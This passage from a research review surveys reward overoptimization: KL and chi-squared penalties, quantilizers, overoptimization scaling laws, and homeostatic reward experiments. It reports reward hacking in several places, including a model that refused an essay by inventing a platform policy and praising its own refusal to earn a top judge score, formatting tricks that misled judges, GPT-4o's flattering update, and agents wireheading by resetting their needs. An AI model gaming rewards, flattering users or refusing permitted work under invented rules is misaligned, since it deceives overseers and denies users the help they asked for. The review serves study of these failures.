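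Training might not find these policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other kinds of policy also score well, and that reward and divergence could instead grow together, perhaps with real gains in utility. They are more pessimistic about setting a target for the divergence, as the thermostat-like controller in early language-model training did. Once a policy reaches the target, training can still raise its reward by making its rare hacks more extreme. Keeping the policy on target then means reducing either the hacking or the quality of its other behavior, and reducing quality lowers the reward less.

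With light-tailed errors the outlook is much better, provided that *X* and *V* are independent. If utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's mean utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence lets the factor exp(*U*/β) split into exp(*V*/β) × exp(*X*/β), so the policy selects for utility exactly as it would if the reward had no error. Suppose *V* and *X* are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 4. The optimal policy raises mean utility by 1/β and mean error by 4/β. Four fifths of the apparent gain is false, but a looser penalty always helps. (The split works at every β only if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.)

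Independence requires more than errors that average zero. Suppose the reward is exact except for answers with a utility between −1 and 1, where it has a large error that averages zero. Almost all the highest rewards then come from large positive errors on these ordinary answers, so stronger selection cannot keep raising utility. Gans's example also violates independence, because the worst answer has the most inflated score. Its scores are bounded, so heavy tails are not the cause. Errors that depend on utility may be a more common problem in practice than heavy tails, since the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed.

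Quantilizers have a similar weakness. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also considers an agent that draws from the base distribution but keeps only options whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is effectively quantilization. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, mean utility falls back to the base level as the threshold rises, because a top score is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from high utility. The quantilizer's cost bound still holds, but lowering *q* eventually adds risk without benefit.

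A cap on the reward removes heavy tails. It also prevents any answer from becoming more than exp(*R*/β) times as likely, where *R* is the range of the rewards. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests caps on a method that uses a reward to steer a model as it writes. Without a cap, stronger steering raised the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated equal to or better than the base model's fell below 40 percent. The tightest cap prevented this decline. But caps can introduce errors of their own. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to care about very large gains or losses.

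### When the base model is an imitator

A tight limit on drift from the base model may do little to limit drift from human behavior, because the base is usually only a model of what people do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins by noting that a policy can have a small KL divergence from a good imitator of people and an infinite one from the people themselves. Suppose cooks never serve raw chicken, and a program that imitates them serves it once in a thousand meals. The divergence of the cooks from the program, the usual measure of imitation, is only 0.001 nats. A trained policy identical to the program has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the cooks, because it sometimes does what they never do.

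Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For any hypothesis about the cooks, there is another that makes the same predictions until the first power cut and then predicts that the cooks will do whatever maximizes the program's score. If the extra instructions take 20 bits to write, the second hypothesis has about a millionth of the first's weight. No observation before the power cut can distinguish the two, so the ratio stays the same until then, however long the imitator watches.

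A policy can therefore wait for the power cut and then pursue the score almost perfectly. Its total divergence from the base model is at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, whether it continues for a day or a century. In general, the divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the goal, the new event and a quantity that sets how closely the policy approaches the maximum. The goal "maximize the total reward" takes very few bits to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

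In another experiment, the language model Mixtral played a teacher and a student. Training changed only the teacher, rewarding it when a second program rated the student's replies as positive. A fixed KL budget covered the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5, which was safer than whatever the student might have said. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model itself made further silence likely, so staying silent used little more of the budget.

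With 10 nats the teacher fell silent less reliably, but GPT-3.5 still preferred the untrained model's conversations 85 percent of the time. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than from the model of it. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, the drift per word was lower but silence was at least as frequent, so the total drift matters more than the drift per word.

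The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has failed to rule out, but not that policies with nearly maximal reward are usually simple, which the theorem also depends on. In addition, no real computer could run the ideal imitator.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns it. Where hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the program asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Under suitable settings, the true account of human behaviour is among the plausible hypotheses with high probability. If it is, the cautious model gives no action a higher probability than the people it imitates do, so limiting a policy's drift from the model also limits its drift from them. Requests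 for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the model, and the method could keep a system from far exceeding human performance. The limit fully excludes only actions that people never take. A policy allowed 0.84 nats of drift could still take an action 5 percent of the time if people take it once in a billion times.

### Penalties that grow faster

Several later proposals replace the KL divergence with a measure that is more sensitive to rare actions. One such measure, the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (π(*y*)/*P*(*y*) − 1)² under the base model. It squares the probability ratio, whereas KL takes the ratio's logarithm. The table shows the highest probability that a policy could give the one-in-a-billion action under each limit, when the limit is set to the level that a quantilizer with *q* ≈ 0.43 would reach.

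| Limit | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.84 nats | 5 percent |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.31 | 1 in 28,000 |
| No action more than 2.31 times as likely | 2.3 in a billion |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places KL, chi-squared and the quantilizer's limit on one scale, the Rényi divergences. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is a function of chi-squared, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer limits. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting a divergence of any order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy tails where a KL limit fails. In the power-law example, moving the threshold from 1,000 to a million reduces the KL divergence to almost zero but raises the chi-squared divergence from 100,000 to 100 million.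 The theorem rules out runaway scores but does not guarantee that utility will improve.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. This prevents any answer from becoming more than 1 + *R*/β times as likely as it was under the base model. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the limit is a factor of 21, compared with 485 million under a KL penalty alone. In Gans's example, a penalty of half the chi-squared divergence alone gives a mean quality of 0.842 at β = 0.005, where the KL penalty gave 0.555. The model still gives only the hack once β falls to 0.0004.

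Their guarantee covers learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. With enough comparisons, the trained model does nearly as well as any policy whose typical answers are well represented in the data. This requires bounded rewards, a standard model of how people choose between answers, and a family of models flexible enough to include the best one. The guarantee protects against errors from too little data, but not against raters who consistently prefer the wrong thing, because it defines the true reward by their preferences. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

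Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, allow for a score that is wrong in itself. They assume only that score and true reward have a correlation ρ above zero under the base policy, and prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. In Gans's example ρ is 0.88. For the KL-regularized model with β = 0.05, the bound guarantees a mean quality of at least 0.824, and the actual value is 0.857. At β = 0.005 it guarantees only 0.542, and the actual value is 0.555. Someone who knew ρ could therefore have stopped in time without knowing which answer was the hack.

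The correlation ρ is hard to estimate. If a developer's sample missed the hack, the estimate would be 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares the situations that the trained policy and the base policy reach over time, along with their actions. A usual KL penalty compares only the actions that the two policies choose in a given situation, but small differences in action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the score put too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, while the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

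On a measure of patient health where higher is better, the base policy scored −72.6, training without a penalty scored −599, and training with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4. A KL penalty on both situations and actions scored −48.9, and a chi-squared penalty on both scored −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Adding situations to the comparison therefore mattered far more here than the choice of divergence. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are the same, and chi-squared did only slightly better than KL.

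Of these penalties, the one on situations comes closest to Bateson's concern with quantities, because it discourages glucose levels that the base policy seldom produced. But its range comes from that policy's record, and it contains no information about what is healthy. If the base policy had kept glucose too high, the penalty would have discouraged the agent from lowering it.

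## Experiments and training practice with learned rewards

A theorem can show that too much optimization pressure does harm, but not where the harm begins for an actual reward model. Measuring that requires knowing the true quality of a great many answers, and human ratings on that scale are too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human raters. Several later experiments copy their design.

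### The rise and fall of the true score

A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and the answer it scored higher counted as better. Gao and colleagues used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of the results. They then optimized a language model against one of these smaller models and tracked its scores from both the smaller model and the gold model.

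The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and the base model scores zero, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, *a* reflects how fast quality improves at first, and *b* how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

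Both formulas imply that quality falls more slowly than it rose. With best-of-*n*, quality returns to the base model's level at four times the divergence at which it peaked, and with reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. A best-of-*n* curve that peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, would need about 24 million draws to lose all its gains. Reinforcement learning can reach such divergences by running for longer. It also diverged much further from the base model than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so 10 nats does not represent the same optimization pressure in both methods.

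Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Making the language model larger had less effect. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, because independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the score's rise.

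Heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts by a chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. On strings of random tokens, the other model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found none that would let a policy gain much reward while staying close to the chat model. A policy that produced the best string 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to cause trouble in these two reward models. Other reward models may differ, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

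A KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted from its base. A larger penalty made the model settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training sooner would. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. In this experiment, the penalty was therefore useful only to someone who already knew roughly where to stop. Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their training settings. Their algorithm also already limited how far each update could move the model from its recent state.

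### How far it pays to go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction *p* of all possible answers relevant. After *M* comparisons, a policy that may drift *K* nats from its base can improve on it by at most

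σ × √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. With 600 comparisons and *p* = 1, the data can support a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and drifting further than about 7.1 nats cannot raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the figures are 5.2 standard deviations and 13.3 nats. Each doubling of the data therefore justifies about 0.7 nats more drift. Since nobody knows *p* for a real model, the formula is more useful for estimating how much the drift budget should grow with the data than for setting its size.

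Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on *M* comparisons, with *M* between 600 and 300,000, used each proxy to choose among as many as 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in *M*. Log *M* without the square root explained almost as much, 99.0 percent. The pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels, and when they reweighted the answers by the KL formula instead of taking the best one. They selected among a base model's answers rather than training a new model, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

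The best KL budget grows as researchers collect more data, so the best amount of optimization pressure is not much like the best amount of calcium for a child, which doesn't depend on how much data nutritionists have.

Quality also peaks and then declines in training methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

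Collecting fresh preferences during training helps. If a developer covers the same total distance *d* in *k* stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues estimate that the final gold score rises by *b* × *d* × log *k*. Going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from two to four. They derived the formula from simplifying assumptions, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern of slower overoptimization and shrinking returns.

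Developers can also stop optimizing too early. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories, with language models as judges and a larger judge as the gold standard. They varied the DPO setting that keeps a model near its base. As they lowered it from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which turns wins in paired comparisons into a rating. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold judge would prefer the higher-rated model's stories about 99 times in 100. The lowest setting they tried gave the best result, so the optimum may be lower still, at least for runs this short.

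In longer runs at a setting of 0.02, some models overoptimized. One model's score rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below that of a model trained with a worse judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories also did not predict how well it would work in training. Models trained with a judge that agreed with the gold standard 79.2 percent of the time wrote better than models trained with a later version that agreed 82.3 percent of the time.

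### Gaming the gold model

These experiments all use the gold model as the ground truth, although it is also a proxy. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on Reddit votes, and it agreed with held-out votes 79 percent of the time. In one run, 94 percent of the stories it rated most highly shared an opening line. When the team asked a different judge to compare stories from two pairs of models, the supposedly better models won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

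Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a far worse case in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Every model trained with the judges that gave a score immediately showed the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's score rose while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

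Other judges had learned to imitate the gold model's reasoning before scoring. With these judges, the gold score rose throughout training, but the team found on reading the answers that this was not a real success. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, one model refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. The gold judge gave this answer 9 out of 9. All of the 100 or so answers the team inspected used the same strategy. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where this small model scored 89.6 percent in creative writing and beat Gemini 2.5.

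Gao and colleagues had expected their curves to fail once models could manipulate the reward model. Here a model with only 8 billion parameters did so, and a graph of gold scores would have shown no overoptimization.

Liu and colleagues also tried KL penalties with one of the judges that scored immediately, using weights from 0.001 to 0.1, but none prevented the hacking. These penalties were rather weak for a score that runs from 0 to 9. By the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, a one-point advantage multiplies an answer's odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, even at the largest weight. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide, but a much larger penalty might have had more effect while also reducing learning.

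### Tests of quantilization and satisficing

A quantilizer's cost bound holds without a gold model, but only if the agent samples from the top fraction of its base distribution. Carey tested how well agents can learn to do this from human demonstrations in three games.

| Game | Score used in training | What Carey wanted | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right at each step | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
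| Hopper | Average forward lean | Hop forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Many points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey had 901 demonstrations of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, he ranked whole demonstrations by the training score, kept the top fraction *q*, and trained a neural network to copy the moves in them. He reports results for *q* = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although the methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5.

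The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, while larger values of *q* made little difference. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

Video Pinball was the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied, because the hidden part of its true reward could only be a penalty. Lack of data may explain the poor result. One percent of the Hopper demonstrations is 38 episodes, but one percent of the pinball games is about four, which is very little for a network to learn from. Another possible reason is that the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while a network that copies moves imperfectly can end up in situations that no demonstration contains.

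Best-of-*n* sampling, which has a similar cost bound, provides larger-scale indirect evidence. Despite this bound, its gold score rose and then fell in Gao's experiments, so developers need another way to find the best setting.

Satisficing has also been partly tested on language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The method guides the model as it writes, without retraining it. At each step, it takes ten candidates for the next token, samples completions of the answer from each, and scores them on every reward. It then uses an approximate formula to give each secondary reward just enough weight to meet its threshold, and chooses the next token with a KL penalty for departing from the base model.

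The threshold for harmlessness came from an experiment in which a reward model scored answers between −36 and 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers above −12 to be harmless, and raising the score further seemed to bring little benefit.

With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign beat a method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. It was ahead on helpfulness by 22.3 percent on one set of prompts, with harmlessness as the secondary goal, and by about 10 percent on another, with humour as the secondary goal. It also did better on a summarization task. The weighted-sum method scored higher on the secondary goals, as expected, because it kept increasing them after SITAlign had stopped.

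These results support setting thresholds for side goals. They are weaker evidence for satisficing as a safety measure, because SITAlign still maximizes its main reward. Its thresholds also apply only to average scores. If half the possible completions scored −2 and half scored −22, they would meet a threshold of −12, although many of those scoring −22 would probably be harmful. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the effect on overoptimization to future work.

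### KL penalties with different rewards

Gao and Liu found no benefit from a KL penalty beyond that of stopping early, but Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues found one in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained small models with three types of reward and tuned the strength of each penalty. The table gives the win rate against reference answers for the learned reward model, and the share of school maths problems solved for the other rewards.

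| Reward | Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
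| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The most striking result is for the larger model with a language-model judge. Without a penalty, training reduced the share of problems it solved from over a third to almost none, and a KL penalty prevented this drop. The hacked answers the team examined contained stray brackets and invented formatting tags that misled the judge.

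Early stopping does not fully explain these gains. In their experiments with a learned reward model, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, including those without a KL penalty, and the penalty still helped. Their results may differ from Gao's because of the models, the data or the algorithm, and no single experiment varies all three.

When the reward came from fixed rules that check the final answer, the KL penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight percentage points. A likely reason is that the penalty limits improvement more when the base model is bad at the task, because the model must drift further from its base to improve. To go from 3 to 52 percent, the smaller model must drift at least 1.1 nats on average, whereas the larger model can go from 37.5 to 73 percent with a drift of about 0.26 nats.

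The gradient penalty did best in every row. It discourages solutions where a small change to the model's parameters would sharply change the reward, on the theory that hacks tend to sit on narrow peaks. It limits optimization without using a record of normal behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues point out that it could also steer a model toward a hack on a broad peak.

They also periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model. For one model with a billion parameters, this raised the share of summaries that a gold model preferred to human-written ones from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. In theory, *i* rounds of this have the same optimal policy as a single run with the penalty divided by *i*, but in practice a single run with a weaker penalty could not match the result. The path that training takes evidently matters in ways that the final KL divergence does not capture.

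An automatic checker may accept some wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that a KL penalty limits how far training can change a model, but not in which direction. Suppose a checker accepts correct answers and a certain trick, and the base model produces nine correct answers for every use of the trick. Both earn the same reward, so the best KL-regularized policy keeps the nine-to-one ratio however long training runs. Without the penalty, training might eliminate the trick or make the model use it every time.

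*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a small experiment in which training without a strong KL penalty reduced hacks. A stronger penalty cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty therefore protects a model only if the base model is better than the one training would otherwise produce.

### What developers do

The KL penalty remains standard in training with learned reward models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually comes at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to each token. Some developers of image generators also use a KL penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) penalizes divergence from the pretrained model to prevent reward hacking, but adjusts the penalty's strength according to the reward because a large penalty slows learning.

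In 2025, some recipes for training reasoning models began to drop the penalty for drifting from the initial model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two examples. Yu and colleagues, who developed DAPO, argued that a large drift need not be suppressed when it leads to better reasoning. Hu and colleagues improved reasoning on a large scale with rule-based rewards alone. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, but the Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

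In 2026, developers tend to keep the penalty for learned rewards but not for checkable answers, which broadly fits the results in the table. There are exceptions, such as Liu and colleagues, who left the penalty out by default even with learned judges because they saw no improvement from it.

These recipes are weak evidence about the KL penalty itself. DAPO also changed how the algorithm limits its updates and which questions it trains on, so its good results could have come from those changes. Training without the penalty is also still restrained, because the usual algorithms clip each update, which keeps the model near its recent state even as it moves away from its original one.

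Developers who describe reward hacking in large training runs attribute it more often to the reward than to the KL penalty. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, because it found them prone to hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Its training objective included a KL penalty, but the company evidently did not consider that enough protection.

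OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, then withdrew it within days. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. We can't tell from this whether a stronger KL penalty would have helped. A penalty strong enough to suppress the flattery might also have suppressed any improvements in the update, and finding out would have required a second training run that differed only in the penalty.

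## Experiments with target ranges

A penalty limits how far a system will go for a reward. Developers can also change the reward so that, past some point, more is no longer better. In theory, such a bounded goal is less risky, although an agent may still go to extremes to meet it. Only a few small experiments have tested whether trained systems stay within such bounds.

### Reward as the relief of a need

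The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals act to reduce drives such as hunger. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) traces how researchers brought this idea into reinforcement learning. Konidaris and Barto built an early model whose reward was a sum of drives, each weighted by its urgency. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead defined reward as the reduction of a drive.

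Let *D*ₜ be the agent's total drive at step *t*. It is zero when every need is satisfied and positive otherwise. The reward for the step is

*r*ₜ = *D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁

A hungry agent that eats gets a positive reward. An agent that grows hungrier, or eats past its target, gets a negative one. Over an episode of *T* steps, the rewards add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ, with *t* = *T* at the end

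In the total relief, every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The final drive can't be negative, so the total relief can't exceed the starting drive. An agent therefore gains nothing by making itself hungry in order to eat again, because it loses as much by getting hungry as it regains by eating.

This sum has an odd feature. An agent that goes hungry for 99 steps and eats at the last moment gets the same total as one that eats at once and stays full. Discounting removes the oddity. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1, the total for a task without an end becomes

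*D*₀ − (1 − γ) × (*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent now loses a little for every step it spends in need. With γ = 0.99, relief worth 0.75 counts in full if it comes immediately, but only about 0.27 if it comes 100 steps later. Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximizing the discounted reward is the same as minimizing the discounted drives.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (November 2026), Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University tested the assumption that an agent has little reason to cheat for relief if it can collect only a limited amount.

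Metoyer used two small puzzles from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Solving either puzzle quickly earns a reward of almost 1. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step until something relieves it, up to a maximum of 1. The drive is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25, or 0.75.

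One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in half of the comparison Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Researchers call this kind of tampering with one's own reward "wireheading". The agents learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models.

The reset reduced the number of training runs that solved DoorKey from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. In KeyCorridor, it reduced the number from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20, although Metoyer had expected 6 runs to succeed with the reset.

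The reward favours solving the puzzle over giving up on it. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, however often it resets its needs. An agent that resets them once and then takes the shortest route to the goal gets nearly all of that 0.75 plus the reward for solving the puzzle. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that every one had a route that solved it with a discounted total reward of at least 1.46. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7, so they had failed to learn the behaviour that the reward favoured.

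These agents' choices stayed close to random, so it would also be misleading to say that they had learned to wirehead. When needs grew slowly, they pressed the reset less often than random choice would. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million training steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had ever begun to solve the puzzle with any regularity.

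Metoyer's explanation is that the reset made relief too easy, though the experiments did not test this. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low without any learning. The reward for solving the puzzle is rare by comparison. PPO rescales its learning signal within each batch of experience, so frequent small amounts of relief may mask the signal from an occasional success. Metoyer speculates that something similar could happen when training language models, where a common method also rescales rewards within a group of answers.

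Charging for the reset restored the task. The table covers one DoorKey setting, with 20 runs at each price.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the puzzle | Presses per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| No reset available | 20 | – |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, agents pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27, well below the 0.75 they could gain from relief. With a penalty of 0.1, random pressing would add up to about 9 in penalties per episode, so agents had a strong reason to stop pressing early in training. They still learned more slowly than agents without the reset. The remedy also requires the designer to recognize tampering when it happens, and a designer who can do that might be able to block it altogether.

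In the same setting, agents with no needs solved the puzzle in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs solved it in all 20 runs when they couldn't reset those needs, but in only 1 when they could. Agents whose needs never grew back learned about as fast, which suggests that the improvement came from a one-time reward for finding the key and opening the door, and probably not from homeostasis.

Some agents without the reset learned a different loop, dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need to grasp. In DoorKey this happened in none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, and in 18 of 20 when they grew by 1/30. At a still faster rate, such agents kept the need to grasp low while the other two needs rose almost to their maximum, and the agents' total relief over an episode was less than −1. Once a need has reached its maximum, neglecting it further no longer lowers this reward,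 although relieving the need would still raise the reward.

When Metoyer turned off PPO's rescaling, none of the 40 agents with the capped reward fell into the loop, but all 20 with an uncapped bonus did, picking up the key about 297 times per episode. This is the study's clearest evidence that bounding a reward helps. But it depends on turning the rescaling off, and agents without needs never learned DoorKey with that setting.

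Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of tests and, from the third round on, recorded a digital fingerprint of the predictions file. Readers can check that the released files match the fingerprints in the paper, but they must rely on Metoyer's statement of when the files were written. The 94 predictions fall under 23 hypotheses, 9 of which the results did not support. The unsupported hypotheses included that a price of 0.1 would leave most runs unsolved, that needs that grow back would speed up learning, and that the key-dropping loop would also appear in KeyCorridor. Metoyer's explanation for the loop, that agents got stuck in it before they first found the goal, also failed, because starting them near the goal left just as many stuck.

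These failures make the successful predictions more credible, but the calculation of the best routes came after the experiments, so it was not one of those predictions. The study also covers only two puzzles and one algorithm. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration, which matters because the failed agents kept acting almost at random.

### Language models with two targets

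*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) tested whether language models can keep to target ranges that the instructions explicitly describe. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its February 2026 revision still covers only the original models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which date from 2024 and are several generations old.

Each model played four text games, with 10 trials of 100 steps per game. At every step it received the rules, the full history, the current state and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

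| Game | What the model had to do | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest without running down the stock | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One target | Keep one variable near its target | Both mostly succeeded |
| Two targets | Keep two independent variables near their targets | Both often drove one far above its target |
| Two growing totals | Divide up to 10 units per step evenly | Both often gave everything to one total |

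In the games with targets, random changes push each variable up or down. The model can add to a variable but not subtract from it, so it has to wait when a variable is too high. It earns 1 point for each unit it adds. If a variable is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of distance. It sees the rewards for each variable separately, without a total.

In its sixth trial with two targets, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets for seven steps. Then it began adding to the second variable, B, when B was already high enough.

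| Step | Added to A and B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0, 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 0, 10 | −2 | 24 |
| 31 | 0, 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 35 | 0, 35 | 6 | 418 |
| 47 | 0, 85 | 2 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 0, 325 | −6 | 10,984 |

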